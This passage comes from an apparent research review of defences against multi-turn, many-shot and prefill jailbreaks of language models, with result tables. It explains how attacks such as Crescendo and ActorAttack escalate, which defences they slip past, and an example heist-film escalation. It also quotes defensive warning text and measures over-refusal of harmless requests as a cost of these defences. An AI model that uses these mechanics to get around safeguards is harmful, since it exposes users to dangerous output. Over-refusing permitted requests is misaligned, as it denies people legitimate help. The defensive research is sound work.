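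Yang and colleagues compared J-Anchor with a fixed refusal vector, with a gated push called CAST, and with AlphaSteer, which learns a push that depends on the model's state and is meant to vanish on harmless inputs. Any-Depth Alignment, a different kind of defence, interrupts the model every 25 tokens to make it reconsider and stops the reply if it detects a refusal. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, the model for which Yang and colleagues could use AlphaSteer's published settings. The attack columns give the share of 313 harmful requests that drew harmful answers.

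| Defence | Short prefill | 500-token prefill | Refusals on XSTest, no prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 42.8% | 87.5% | 60.8% |
| CAST (gated) | 53.4% | 86.9% | 6.8% |
| AlphaSteer (state-dependent) | 20.5% | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, with trained detector | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% |

The fixed vector failed in the same way as in the invented example, but more severely. It made the model refuse most of the harmless requests and still let through 42.8 percent of the attacks. AlphaSteer looked promising against one sentence of compliance but failed against 500 tokens of it, which resembles a defence that raises the intercept of an attack curve without flattening it. The success rate of attacks against J-Anchor did not rise between the two lengths, but two lengths are too few to establish a trend.

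AlphaSteer probably failed because it uses only the current activation. Its steering is designed to vanish when the activation resembles those of harmless requests, so it vanishes once enough compliant text has moved the activation into that range. J-Anchor stores the model's representation of the request from before the attack and keeps correcting the activation toward it.

That memory seems to matter more than the Jacobian lens. Yang and colleagues replaced their word-based directions with a difference of means and kept the restoration rule. Llama then gave harmful answers 1.3 percent of the time under the short prefill and 4.5 percent under the deep one, far closer to J-Anchor's rates than to the fixed vector's. They had tuned this version on the same attacks, which makes its results look slightly better than they should. Random directions under the same rule left rates of 49.5 and 80.5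 percent, so the direction does matter on Llama. But on Gemma 4 E4B, random directions reduced attack success to 0.3 percent, so the Gemma results are weak evidence about refusal in particular.

J-Anchor was weakest on Qwen3-8B, where 11.5 percent of the deep prefills still succeeded. Qwen3-8B is a much smaller member of one of the two model families on which Lu and colleagues tested capping.

Whether Any-Depth Alignment or J-Anchor refuses more harmless requests depends heavily on what the judge model counts as a refusal. With the main judge, Any-Depth Alignment refused far more than J-Anchor on three of the four models. On Qwen3.5-4B, it refused 40.8 percent of the XSTest requests, against 6.4 percent for J-Anchor. When a different judge scored the same replies, the figures were 4.8 and 6.8 percent, and Any-Depth Alignment refused fewer than J-Anchor on all four models. However, it lowered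 scores on grade-school mathematics by 8 to 9 points on two of the models, and was worse than J-Anchor against deep prefills on Gemma.

### Where the anchor would go in a conversation

Yang and colleagues measured over-refusal on single harmless requests with no prefill. In a real conversation, every message after the first follows compliant text, almost all of it harmless. It is an open question whether J-Anchor causes over-refusal at turn 20 of an ordinary chat, or in a crime novel full of words like "illegal" and "dangerous". The risk is greater for the novel, because a raised harmfulness reading at the start of a scene would set a high refusal target for the whole scene.

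A harder problem is that J-Anchor depends on a moment when the model has seen the harmful request but none of the attack. A prefill attack always provides one, because the attacker's text comes after the request. In a many-shot jailbreak, the hundreds of compliant examples come before the request, so the reading just before the reply already reflects them. Ackerman and Panickssery's attempt to steer a model against such prompts failed, though with a simpler method. Crescendo also lacks such a moment, because the request at turn 1 is innocent and gives no reason to refuse, and by turn 8 the earlier turns have already influenced the model.

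Showing the model only the latest message may not give a clean reading of harmfulness during a Crescendo attack, because each message is chosen to look innocent on its own. A service could instead base every later target on the highest harmfulness reading from any turn so far. That reading could never fall, which would help when a conversation gradually turned harmful, but it would also stay high for a worried parent who asked about poisons at turn 2 and about dinner at turn 15.

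No published study appears to re-anchor the refusal signal strictly once per turn. Testing this would not need many new components, because J-Anchor already measures harmfulness at the start of each reply.

### Do single-prompt directions fit late turns?

Whether such a defence can work depends on whether the harmfulness reading stays reliable as a conversation escalates. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested this in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under the Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming attacks. They built one harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests presented alone, and another from the last turns of attack conversations and matching harmless ones. They measured how well each direction separated harmful conversations from harmless ones at different stages.

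Harmful conversations became easier to tell apart from harmless ones as they went on, especially in the middle and later layers. The separation was clearest when the model received the whole conversation as separate turns, and generally worse when it received only the latest message or the entire exchange combined into one message. The model therefore seems to accumulate information about harm across turns, and a detector that reads single messages would miss some of it.

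This seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that a model's representation of its harmful reply moves toward harmless data as Crescendo's turns accumulate. But Husieva and Alvarez measured representations at the end of the user's message, before the model answers, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured them on the reply. A model could represent the user's request as harmful and still represent its own answer as harmless.

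The result also differs from the fading harmfulness in J-Anchor, probably because the attacks unfold differently. With a prefill, each new token puts the request further back in the context, whereas a Crescendo attacker asks for something more explicit each turn. Husieva and Alvarez suggest this escalation as a possible reason for the rising separation. Part of what their direction detects may therefore be blunter wording late in the conversation, which is less help at turn 4, when a defence would ideally act.

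The direction built from single requests was less reliable than the one built from final turns, with more variation across layers. Directions from Crescendo and ActorAttack were moderately similar, while those from X-Teaming were nearly perpendicular to both. A direction from one attack still worked to some extent on the others, but usually less well than on the attack it came from.

There is less evidence about refusal. Husieva and Alvarez used the difference between successful and failed attacks as a stand-in for it, and found that this direction was inconsistent across models and only weakly aligned with harmfulness. They tested no defence, but a developer who takes a refusal direction from single prompts and pushes along it at turn 8 is assuming that it still represents refusal there, which nobody has shown. A detector trained on several kinds of multi-turn attack would be a safer way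 to measure harmfulness.

### Does the push last?

The effect of steering along the right direction also has to last for the rest of the conversation. In *Model vs. User*, the effect of fixed steering on a model's values faded even when the simulated user pushed the same way. The study also included users who argued against the steering. It covered three models over ten turns and two pairs of competing values, universalism against power and self-direction against security. After each reply, a probe trained on labelled text measured which value of the pair the model expressed more strongly. The steering was switched off during this measurement so that it could not affect the reading directly.

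When the steering and the user pulled in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's default leaning usually prevailed. This could favour refusal, since a trained model refuses plainly harmful requests by default. But the closest cases in the study were mixed, so a default leaning helps without guaranteeing the outcome. When researchers steered toward universalism, which the models already leaned toward, and the user argued for power, two of the three models moved further toward universalism between turn 1 and turn 10. When the researchers steered toward self-direction, also a default leaning, and the user argued for security, all three models moved away from self-direction under fixed steering.

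One of the methods recalculated its strength at each turn, which makes it the closest published relative of re-anchoring. It multiplies the maximum strength α by a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the model moves away from the target:

α′ = α · σ(−p)

Here p is the projection onto the steering direction and σ is the logistic function. The push is 12 percent of its maximum when p is 2 and 88 percent when p is −2.

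The adjusted push mostly held up no better than a constant one. In the hardest test, the researchers steered the models toward power while the user argued for universalism. The three models drifted back toward the user by −0.14, 0.91 and 0.35 standard deviations of the probe's scores with the constant push, and by 0.97, 0.99 and 0.73 with the adjusted push. Across both pairs of values, the models drifted further with the adjusted push in five of six such comparisons.

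A likely reason is that the adjusted push can never exceed α. It is always weaker than the constant push, and approaches the same strength only once the model has already drifted. A floor such as capping, or a target such as J-Anchor's, has no such limit. The comparison therefore doesn't count against re-anchoring in general, but it shows that adapting at every turn is not enough if the correction can't grow as fast as the refusal signal erodes.

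Constant activation steering drifted less than system-prompt instructions in five of the same six comparisons, but conversations became less coherent in one steering direction. The researchers had already chosen the smallest strength that gave a clear effect, so a service would have little room to increase it to make the effect last longer.

### Harmless steering that weakens refusal

A service that steers for refusal may also steer for other things, such as tone or thoroughness, and that steering can undo some of the defence. The clearest evidence is the control condition in *Constitutional adapters*. The researchers expected the add-ons trained on the careful-work handbook, which was unrelated to safety, to do little, but they made most of the single-message attacks more successful. PAIR's success rate rose from 44 percent to nearly 100 percent, and that of one family of jailbreak templates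 rose from 56 percent to more than 90 percent in every training run.

There were exceptions. The handbook LoRAs made the model more resistant to requests that disguise a harmful question by putting it in the past tense, and Crescendo's success rate hardly changed, since it was already 99 percent.

The handbook add-ons weakened the defence without simply learning the reverse of the refusal direction. The directions in the ReLU steers were nearly at right angles to it. If the add-ons had worked by suppressing refusal, applying them in reverse should have strengthened it, but when the researchers tried this, the defence weakened as well. Moving the model away from its usual state in either direction seems to have been enough to weaken the defence, much as ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety training.

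These were small add-ons to a 4-billion-parameter model, and they were trained on millions of words of synthetic text, so a gentle push toward a friendlier tone may have a far smaller effect. A developer can easily check by running the same attacks with each harmless push switched on, both alone and together with the refusal defence. The combination needs its own test because a refusal direction or threshold chosen on the unsteered model may no longer work well once another push has shifted the activations.

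## Training a safety boundary on multi-turn attacks

Refusal steering pushes an already trained model toward refusing, and it barely slowed Crescendo. Training can instead change how a model represents harmful content. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a well-known method of this kind, which retrains a model so that its representations of harmful content become scrambled and it can't finish a dangerous answer. Because circuit breakers target harmful content rather than a particular way of eliciting it, they should also work against attacks that were not in the training data.

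With circuit breakers, unseen single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8 percent of the time on average. But *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, reports that automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2 percent of the time against a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2 percent against the original model.

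### What a circuit breaker changes

Circuit-breaker training uses two sets of example exchanges, one harmful and one ordinary, and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. For each harmful exchange, it penalises the model by

max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

where h_original is the frozen copy's activation on the reply, h_new is the activation of the model in training, and cos is their cosine similarity. Suppose the original activation is (4, 3). A new activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 with it, so the penalty is 0.96. At (−3, 4) the two are at right angles, the penalty is zero and training stops pushing. A second term keeps the model's activations on ordinary exchanges close to their original values.

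When Bullwinkel and colleagues asked the retrained model for a blog post promoting self-harm, it produced a few broken phrases and then repeated one meaningless fragment. It answered other direct requests with an ordinary refusal.

### Why Crescendo gets through

Bullwinkel and colleagues aimed 20 automated attacks at each of ten goals. The attacking model had up to ten turns per attack and could withdraw a failed message and try another up to ten times. The circuit breakers greatly reduced attack success for a few goals but had little effect on most. The success rate for obtaining a Molotov cocktail manual fell from 55.6 to 7.1 percent. For six of the ten goals the rate changed by less than ten percentage points, and for one of these, converting a firearm to automatic fire, it rose from 52.9 to 62.5 percent.

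These per-goal figures are rough. A rate of 7.1 percent is impossible with 20 runs, so the counts must omit some runs, and the automatic judge did not always apply the researchers' definition of success. But these errors are much too small to explain the gap between 3.8 and 54.2 percent.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' evidence that earlier turns lead the model to represent a Crescendo reply as harmless comes from five successful attacks they carried out by hand. They trained a small classifier on activations from single exchanges, and it was right more than 99 percent of the time on new ones. They then used it to label each token of the final reply as harmful or harmless while varying how many earlier turns the model read.

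The share of tokens labelled harmful usually dropped sharply when the model was given just one earlier exchange along with the last. The same reply looked harmful again when a blunt statement of the goal replaced the history. Hiding the model's own earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations but hardly changed it in others, so the user's messages probably account for much of the drop.

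This fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion that no single Crescendo turn looks harmful enough to trigger a refusal. If so, a circuit breaker trained on openly harmful requests would not be triggered either.

The classifier may be responding to some other difference between single exchanges and conversations, as the paper acknowledges. All five conversations were successful attacks, so they don't show how a failed Crescendo attack differs inside the model. But if the explanation is right, the problem is the training examples rather than the idea of scrambling harmful representations, and adding multi-turn attacks to the training data should help.

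### X-Boundary

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind the Assistant Axis, trained a safety boundary on multi-turn attacks in *X-Boundary*. They started with 1,680 multi-turn conversations from the paper that introduced ActorAttack and paired the harmful queries with harmful answers for the model to unlearn.

On Qwen2.5-7B, training on harmful single exchanges alone lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 76 to 63 percent and Crescendo's from 62 to 30 percent. Adding the multi-turn examples lowered the rates to 15.5 and 12 percent. This further drop supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' diagnosis. But the training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.7 to 34 percent on OR-Bench and from 14.7 to 43.7 percent on PHTest.

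Lu, Liu and colleagues trace these refusals to an imprecise boundary. A question about the harmful effects of methamphetamine on the body is suitable for a health class, but the model represents it much as it represents harmful exchanges about the drug. Training that disrupts one representation also disrupts the other. They call such harmless but sensitive examples boundary-safe, and X-Boundary tries to move them away from the harmful ones. It uses three groups of training examples:

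- the erase set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, from both single messages and multi-turn attacks;
- the retain set contains ordinary conversations, boundary-safe requests with helpful answers, and refusals of harmful requests;
- the separate set contains pairs, each made of a boundary-safe exchange and a refusal of a harmful request.

For the boundary-safe examples, they sampled 500 prompts from a large collection related to OR-Bench and had GPT-4o write helpful answers. The training loss is a weighted sum with one term for each set:

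L = c_r · L_retain + c_e · L_erase + c_s · L_separate

The erase term is the circuit-breaker penalty given above. The retain term is the distance between the model's new activation on an example and its original one, so any movement adds to the loss. The separate term is

max(0, cos(new activation on the refusal, original activation on the boundary-safe exchange))

and falls to zero when the two are at right angles.

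Pushing boundary-safe questions away from refusals helps keep them apart from harmful content, because the other two terms together move most harmful exchanges toward the refusals. The scrambled harmful exchanges move with the refusals, and a boundary-safe question that lies far from both is less likely to trigger a refusal.

The terms also conflict. Suppose a boundary-safe question has the activation (1, 0) and a refusal has (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.6, so the separate term pushes the refusal toward (0, 1). But the refusal is also in the retain set, so the retain term penalises moving it there, a distance of about 0.63. The weights on the terms determine the compromise. The erase and separate weights start high and fall during training, while the retain weight starts near zero and rises, so training first concentrates on breaking up harmful representations and later on preserving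 everything else.

### X-Boundary against other training methods

Lu, Liu and colleagues compared X-Boundary with four other ways of training on the same kind of multi-turn data: refusal fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce refusals; preference training, which teaches it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer; gradient ascent, which trains it away from harmful answers; and circuit breakers. They used ActorAttack and Crescendo, as well as RedQueen, in which the attacker claims to be trying to prevent harm. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The refusal column averages the published rates on four sets of harmless prompts.

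| Training | ActorAttack success | RedQueen success | Crescendo success | Harmless prompts refused | Programming tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.4% | 59.2% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 19.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 37.2% | 54.3% |
| Preference training | 17.5% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 58.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 18.6% | 62.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 34.8% | 59.8% |
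| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 14.8% | 59.8% |

X-Boundary stopped no more attacks than circuit breakers trained on multi-turn data, but its over-refusal rate was 20 points lower. The "about 20%" reduction that Lu, Liu and colleagues advertise is this difference from circuit breakers. X-Boundary still refused more harmless prompts than the undefended model, and on PHTest the rate rose from 13.7 to 28.7 percent.

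Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by less than half a point. Refusal fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a model to refuse, lowered the programming score by almost 5 points. The Crescendo rates are all even numbers, which suggests 50 attacks per model, so the difference between 8 and 10 percent is probably one conversation.

X-Boundary did somewhat better on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, cutting ActorAttack's success rate from 71.5 to 25 percent while raising the average over-refusal rate only from 4.8 to 7.8 percent.

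Extra boundary-safe examples do not fully replace the separate term. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the examples without the term reduced refusals on OR-Bench from 34 to 6.3 percent, but the examples came from the same source as that test. On XSTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand, refusals fell only from 20.4 to 18 percent. Adding the term then reduced them to 10.4 percent, and reduced refusals on PHTest from 25 to 15 percent. ActorAttack's success rate rose by two points, a small drawback given the drop in refusals on prompts unlike the training data.

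The results on reasoning models are weaker. X-Boundary lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5 to 34 percent on a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and from 79 to 43.5 percent on a similar Qwen model. The over-refusal rates reported for these two models are identical on all four test sets. That looks like a copying error, so at least one of the models has no reliable over-refusal figures.

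### The conversation as a moving state

X-Boundary changes a model's weights, so a developer has to repeat the training for every model. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) instead puts a filter in front of an unmodified model. The idea comes from control engineering, where a barrier function marks the states in which a machine such as a robot is safe, and a controller blocks commands that would take it outside them.

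Their neural barrier function treats the conversation as a state that each message moves. A small pretrained model turns the user's message at turn k into an embedding u_k, and a learned network f updates the state x:

x_k = f(x_(k−1), u_k), starting from x_0 = 0

A second network predicts the embedding of the model's reply from the state and the message. Training both networks on real conversations should make the state encode whatever in the history affects the next reply.

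The filter therefore monitors an embedding of the dialogue rather than the defended model's activations, so it works in front of closed models such as GPT-4o. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to the model's internal states and corrects them token by token as the model writes.

Only the user's messages change the state in these equations. The model's replies serve as training targets but have no effect on the filter once it is running. Salmani and Lewis suspected that an assistant's own earlier concessions drive much of its later failure, but this filter would treat a model that had refused three times the same as one that had complied three times if the user's messages were the same.

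### The barrier and the condition on each turn

To teach the filter what is unsafe, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade every reply in the training conversations from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). A third network estimates, before the model answers, how likely each grade is for the coming reply. Its output is

h(x_(k−1), u_k) = P(unsafe grade) − P(most likely safe grade)

If the unsafe grade has a probability of 0.3 and the most likely safe grade 0.4, h is −0.1 and the message looks acceptable. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3 instead, h is 0.1. The other safe grades don't affect h, so it can be positive even when a safe reply is more likely than not.

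The barrier function extends this from one message to everything the user might plausibly send next:

φ(x) = (largest value of h(x, u) over plausible messages u) + η

where η is a safety margin of zero or more. The safe region is the set of states with φ(x) below zero, in which no plausible next message draws an unsafe reply.

At every turn, the current state must be in the safe region, and so must every state that a plausible next message could lead to. The second condition excludes replies that are harmless in themselves but leave the conversation one message away from a jailbreak.

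In practice nobody can list all plausible messages, so Hu and colleagues assume that the messages in their recorded attacks are the worst possible ones. Training then adds a penalty when the network rates a safe message as unsafe, and another when it rates the next message as unsafe. The second penalty skips the last three turns of each attack, when it may be too late to keep the conversation safe. This penalty seems to help, since ActorAttack succeeded against Llama 3 8B 12 percent of the time with it and 24.5 percent without it.

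For each incoming message, the filter computes h and, if h + η is zero or more, blocks the message before it reaches the model. This is its only check, so the theory's guarantee depends on the learned networks being accurate and on real attackers being no cleverer than the recorded ones.

In one example, an attacker uses Crescendo to seek instructions for a bank robbery by asking about films. The first two messages, on the appeal of heist films and on famous examples, score −0.5567 and −0.6227. A question about how the characters plan their heists scores −0.0010, and one about their getaways scores −0.0011. The sixth message requests an outline of a heist and scores 0.0002, so the filter blocks it. A replacement message asking for an example from a film scores −0.0009 and gets through, and GPT-4o grades the reply a 3.

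### Results and the choice of margin

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) lists four attack methods in its filter's training data: ActorAttack, Crescendo, Acronym and Opposite-day. All the training conversations were with GPT-3.5-turbo, but the filter also protected other models. With a margin of 0.001, ActorAttack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 60 to 3.5 percent, and Crescendo's fell from 56.5 to 26 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already more resistant, and Crescendo's success rate against it fell from 21.5 to 12 percent.

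The margin matters a great deal, as the results for Llama 3 8B show:

| Filter | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 45.0% | 40.5% | 66.0% | 7.8% |
| Margin 0 | 12.0% | 36.0% | 31.0% | 64.5% | 8.7% |
| Margin 0.001 | 4.0% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 46.7% | 9.6% |

With no margin, the filter did little to stop Crescendo, although Crescendo was in its training data. The stricter margin stopped many more attacks but lowered the MMLU score by 19 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter blocking unfamiliar questions asked without context.

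If a blocked question counts as a wrong answer and blocking is unrelated to difficulty, the score implies that the filter blocked about 29 percent of the questions. The same calculation for Phi-4, another model tested, also gives about 29 percent. The match is consistent with a filter that doesn't depend on the model behind it.

XSTest would not have revealed this problem. Refusals on XSTest rose by less than two points, while nearly a third of the exam questions apparently went unanswered. The requests in XSTest sound dangerous, but the stricter filter seems to go wrong mainly on questions unlike anything in its training data.

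The example conversation suggests why such a small margin has a large effect. Several of its scores are within about 0.001 of zero, so a margin of 0.001 can change the verdict on many messages.

### The August 2026 evaluation

Miah and colleagues tested the filter on Llama 3.1 8B with seven multi-turn attacks and 120 harmful goals. They used the released version with no margin.

| Attack | In the filter's training data | Success, no defence | Success with the filter |
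|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | yes | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| Crescendo | yes | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| ICON | no | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| AMA | no | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | no | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| X-Teaming | no | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | no | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Average | | 74.9% | 50.6% |

The filter stopped two attacks almost completely and hardly affected three others. Miah and colleagues conclude that it generalises to some styles of attack but not others, though whether an attack was in the training data doesn't predict how well the filter works against it. ICON, which wraps harmful requests in an authoritative framework, was new to the filter and almost always failed, while Crescendo usually succeeded.

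One possible reason is that X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks automate the search for messages that work, so they may find wordings that the filter lets through. This doesn't explain everything, because AMA also searches and did much worse. With the filter, ICON needed about 31 times as much effort per success as without it, while Chain-of-Attacks needed only 1.1 times as much.

On Crescendo, the independent result closely matches the original. With no margin, Hu and colleagues cut the attack's success by a fifth, from 45 to 36 percent, and Miah and colleagues also cut it by about a fifth. The original study's stronger results used a margin of 0.001, which Miah and colleagues did not test. Their 50.6 percent is therefore a fair measure of the released filter, but not of the strictest one.

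Even at the looser setting, the filter reduced full compliance with the harmless prompts in PHTest from 93.2 to 82.5 percent, though it hardly changed full compliance on XSTest.

Miah and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, which trains the model to weigh an innocent and a malicious reading of the conversation before each reply. Attacks on it succeeded 14.5 percent of the time on average, but they had trained it on five of the seven attacks. The other two, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, succeeded 20 and 19.2 percent of the time, still well below their rates against the filter.

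### Attacks outside the training data

X-Boundary and the barrier function are hard to compare on Crescendo because the attack's success rate against the undefended model varies so much between tests. Against undefended Llama 3 8B, Crescendo succeeded 34 percent of the time in Lu, Liu and colleagues' tests, 45 percent in Hu and colleagues' and 64.2 percent in Bullwinkel and colleagues'.

Relative reductions are a little safer to compare. X-Boundary cut Crescendo's success by about 70 percent, and the barrier function cut it by 20 percent with no margin and 60 percent with the stricter margin. X-Boundary's multi-turn training data was built around a different attack, whereas the barrier function was trained on Crescendo itself. X-Boundary's lead is therefore more impressive than it looks, though it rests on perhaps 50 conversations per model.

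X-Boundary also stopped RedQueen almost completely on Llama 3 8B. This is weaker evidence that the multi-turn training helps, because on Qwen2.5-7B, training on harmful single exchanges alone had already lowered RedQueen's success rate from 39.5 to 11.5 percent.

Hu and colleagues ran their own test on unseen attacks by leaving ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of training. On Llama 3 8B, ActorAttack then succeeded 17.5 percent of the time and Opposite-day 15 percent, compared with over 40 percent for each without a defence. Refusal fine-tuning with the same attacks left out did about as well on ActorAttack (18 percent) and somewhat worse on Opposite-day (21 percent). The later evaluation shows that results on two held-out attacks are weak evidence of how a defence will do against five others.

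No equally broad test of X-Boundary appears to exist, and Miah and colleagues cite it without testing it. They did test two other defences that fine-tune a model on multi-turn attacks. On average, attacks succeeded 44.4 percent of the time against X-Guard and 37.5 percent of the time against Red-Queen-Guard. Both defences did better than the barrier function, but their protection was also uneven, since ICON still succeeded 80 percent of the time against Red-Queen-Guard. X-Boundary would probably have gaps too under the same seven attacks.

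### Long harmless conversations on sensitive subjects

There are no published results for X-Boundary or the barrier function on long harmless conversations about drugs, weapons, crime or abuse. X-Boundary's four over-refusal tests all use single prompts. Hu and colleagues include a general test of multi-turn conversation, on which Llama 3 8B's score fell from 7.96 to 7.42 out of 10 at the stricter margin, but the test isn't about sensitive subjects.

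X-Boundary's boundary-safe examples are single prompts, while its multi-turn examples on dangerous subjects are all attacks. Although the retain set includes ordinary conversations, a model trained this way might learn that a long discussion approaching a dangerous subject is usually an attack. Adding multi-turn attacks to the training data made Qwen2.5-7B refuse far more harmless single prompts. The boundary-safe examples reversed much of that increase, but the improvement was on single prompts, like the examples themselves.

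With the barrier function, earlier messages affect the verdict on later ones, so a film student's legitimate question could be blocked. In the heist conversation, the question about how characters plan their heists scored −0.0010, right at the edge of being blocked with a margin of 0.001, the setting that gave the best safety results. The replacement question about a scene in a film scored −0.0009 and would be blocked. A student who asked about the same scene after the same opening messages would be blocked too. Hu and colleagues warn that overly strict filtering could limit legitimate research, education and creative work.

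Miah and colleagues have already built conversations that could test this. They took 600 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and had a model write up to three earlier turns for each, escalating step by step toward the final question as in a Crescendo attack. The final question is still one that a model should answer. They used these conversations for training but measured over-refusal on single prompts, as others had done. A researcher could write a new set with ten or twenty turns, pair each harmless conversation with a matching attack, and count how often X-Boundary and the barrier function each block the harmless one.

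## Warnings, safe examples and reminders placed in the context

X-Boundary requires retraining the model, and the barrier function requires a trained filter. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model may be unable to use either, but it controls the text the model receives. It can add a warning, an example of a refusal or a reminder of the rules to the user's messages. The added text can be as short as a sentence or two, and it works with closed models because it doesn't change the weights.

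### A warning around a many-shot prompt

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested two defences that add text to the context against their own many-shot attack on Claude 2.0. One was In-Context Defense, which Wei and colleagues had proposed in 2023. It puts examples of refusals before the incoming prompt, in the hope that the model will learn to refuse from examples just as it learns to comply from them. Anil and colleagues took 20 extra harmful questions, recorded Claude 2.0's refusals, checked them by hand, and placed the same 20 question-and-refusal pairs before every attack.

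The other, Cautionary Warning Defense, puts plain text before and after the prompt. The opening paragraph tells the model that the next question may try to trick it into going against its values, and that it should feel free to refuse. It adds that the question may be harmless, so the model should consider the intent carefully. One more line follows the user's question: "(Remember, only reply if it does not conflict with your principles.)"

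They tested both defences on attacks of 8 to 205 shots. At 205 shots, on questions about deception, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time without a defence, 54 percent with the refusal examples and 2 percent with the warning. At every length, the refusal examples helped a little and the warning kept the success rate low.

The often-quoted drop from 61 to 2 percent is accurate, but it describes one category of harm, at one prompt length, on one model. In Anthropic's announcement of the research, Anil and colleagues say that it happened "in one case" and group the technique with methods that classify a prompt before modifying it. The experiment in the paper used no classifier and added the warning to every attack. A service that warned the model only about suspicious prompts would spare ordinary users the extra text, but it would lose the protection whenever its classifier missed an attack.

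The warning may have done so much better because the 20 refusals made up only 9 percent of the examples in a 205-shot prompt and stood furthest from the reply. Anil and colleagues thought that more refusals might counter a longer attack, but they considered a defence impractical if it had to grow with the attack. The warning doesn't rely on outnumbering the harmful examples, and part of it comes after the attacker's text, immediately before the reply. Anil and colleagues did not test the two halves of the warning separately, so it is unclear which one mattered.

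Anil and colleagues measured the warning's effect by attack success rather than NLL, so their results can't show whether it removed the effect of extra shots or only postponed it beyond 205 shots. They left measuring its effect on harmless prompts for later work.

### One safe example after the question

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) also uses refusal examples but changes where they are placed. Its method, SafeEnd, adds a single example after the attacker's final question. In it, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." The example is the same for every user, model and attack.

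They compared positions on Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table gives attack success rates.

| Position of the safe example | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the question | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The second row fits Anil and colleagues' result, since a refusal at the front again had little effect. One refusal at the end had far more effect than 20 had at the front, though the two results come from different models. The position test also makes it more likely that most of the 2024 warning's effect came from its closing line.

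### The argument from fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues did not present SafeEnd as a matter of position alone. They derive it from an account of why many-shot attacks work, which treats the harmful examples as a small, temporary round of fine-tuning. The argument runs as follows:

1. Safety training gives harmful requests a region of activation space that triggers refusal. Harmful examples in the context move the activation of the final question out of that region, toward the one for harmless requests.
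2. Reading a piece of context has the same effect on a layer's output as a small change to the layer's weights.
3. Together, these changes resemble a step of gradient descent (the standard training procedure, which adjusts weights to make the training answers more likely) on the attacker's questions and answers.
4. If the step is small, the resulting shift in the activation is proportional to it, so a step in the opposite direction can cancel it.
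5. A safe example supplies that opposite step, and the total shift is the harmful shift plus the safe one.
6. One safe example can offset many harmful ones because safety training maps a wide range of harmful requests onto one compact refusal region. An example that ends in a refusal therefore gives a large, concentrated update, whereas the harmful examples give small, scattered ones.

The evidence for step 1 is good. Chen and colleagues placed 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples before the same harmful question in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and plotted the activation at the question's last token. After one example, the activations lay among those of harmful requests. After 16, they lay entirely on the harmless side, and the activations for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between the two. They describe each example as adding a consistent displacement. But the number of examples doubled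 at each stage, so roughly even spacing would mean that each new example moved the activation less than the one before, which would fit the power law better.

Steps 2 and 3 rest on earlier work by Dherin and colleagues, who showed how to rewrite the effect of context as a change in weights. Chen and colleagues' formula for that change contains no training loss and no target answers. Reading harmful examples may well resemble fine-tuning on them, but this is an assumption and doesn't follow from the formula.

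That equation also has trouble with the length of the attack. It takes the average of the updates from the N examples and multiplies it by a step size η:

shift ≈ −(η / N) × (sum over the N examples of each example's effect)

If every example has an effect of 1, the average is 1 whether the prompt contains 16 examples or 256. Unless η grows with the number of examples, the formula doesn't explain why longer attacks work better, and Chen and colleagues give no rule for how η would grow.

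Step 5 fits the position test poorly. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, yet moving the safe example from the front to the end cut the success rate from 58.0 to 4.2 percent. A more basic problem is that Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so text after the question can't change the question's activations. A safe example placed there can affect only later tokens, including those where the reply begins.

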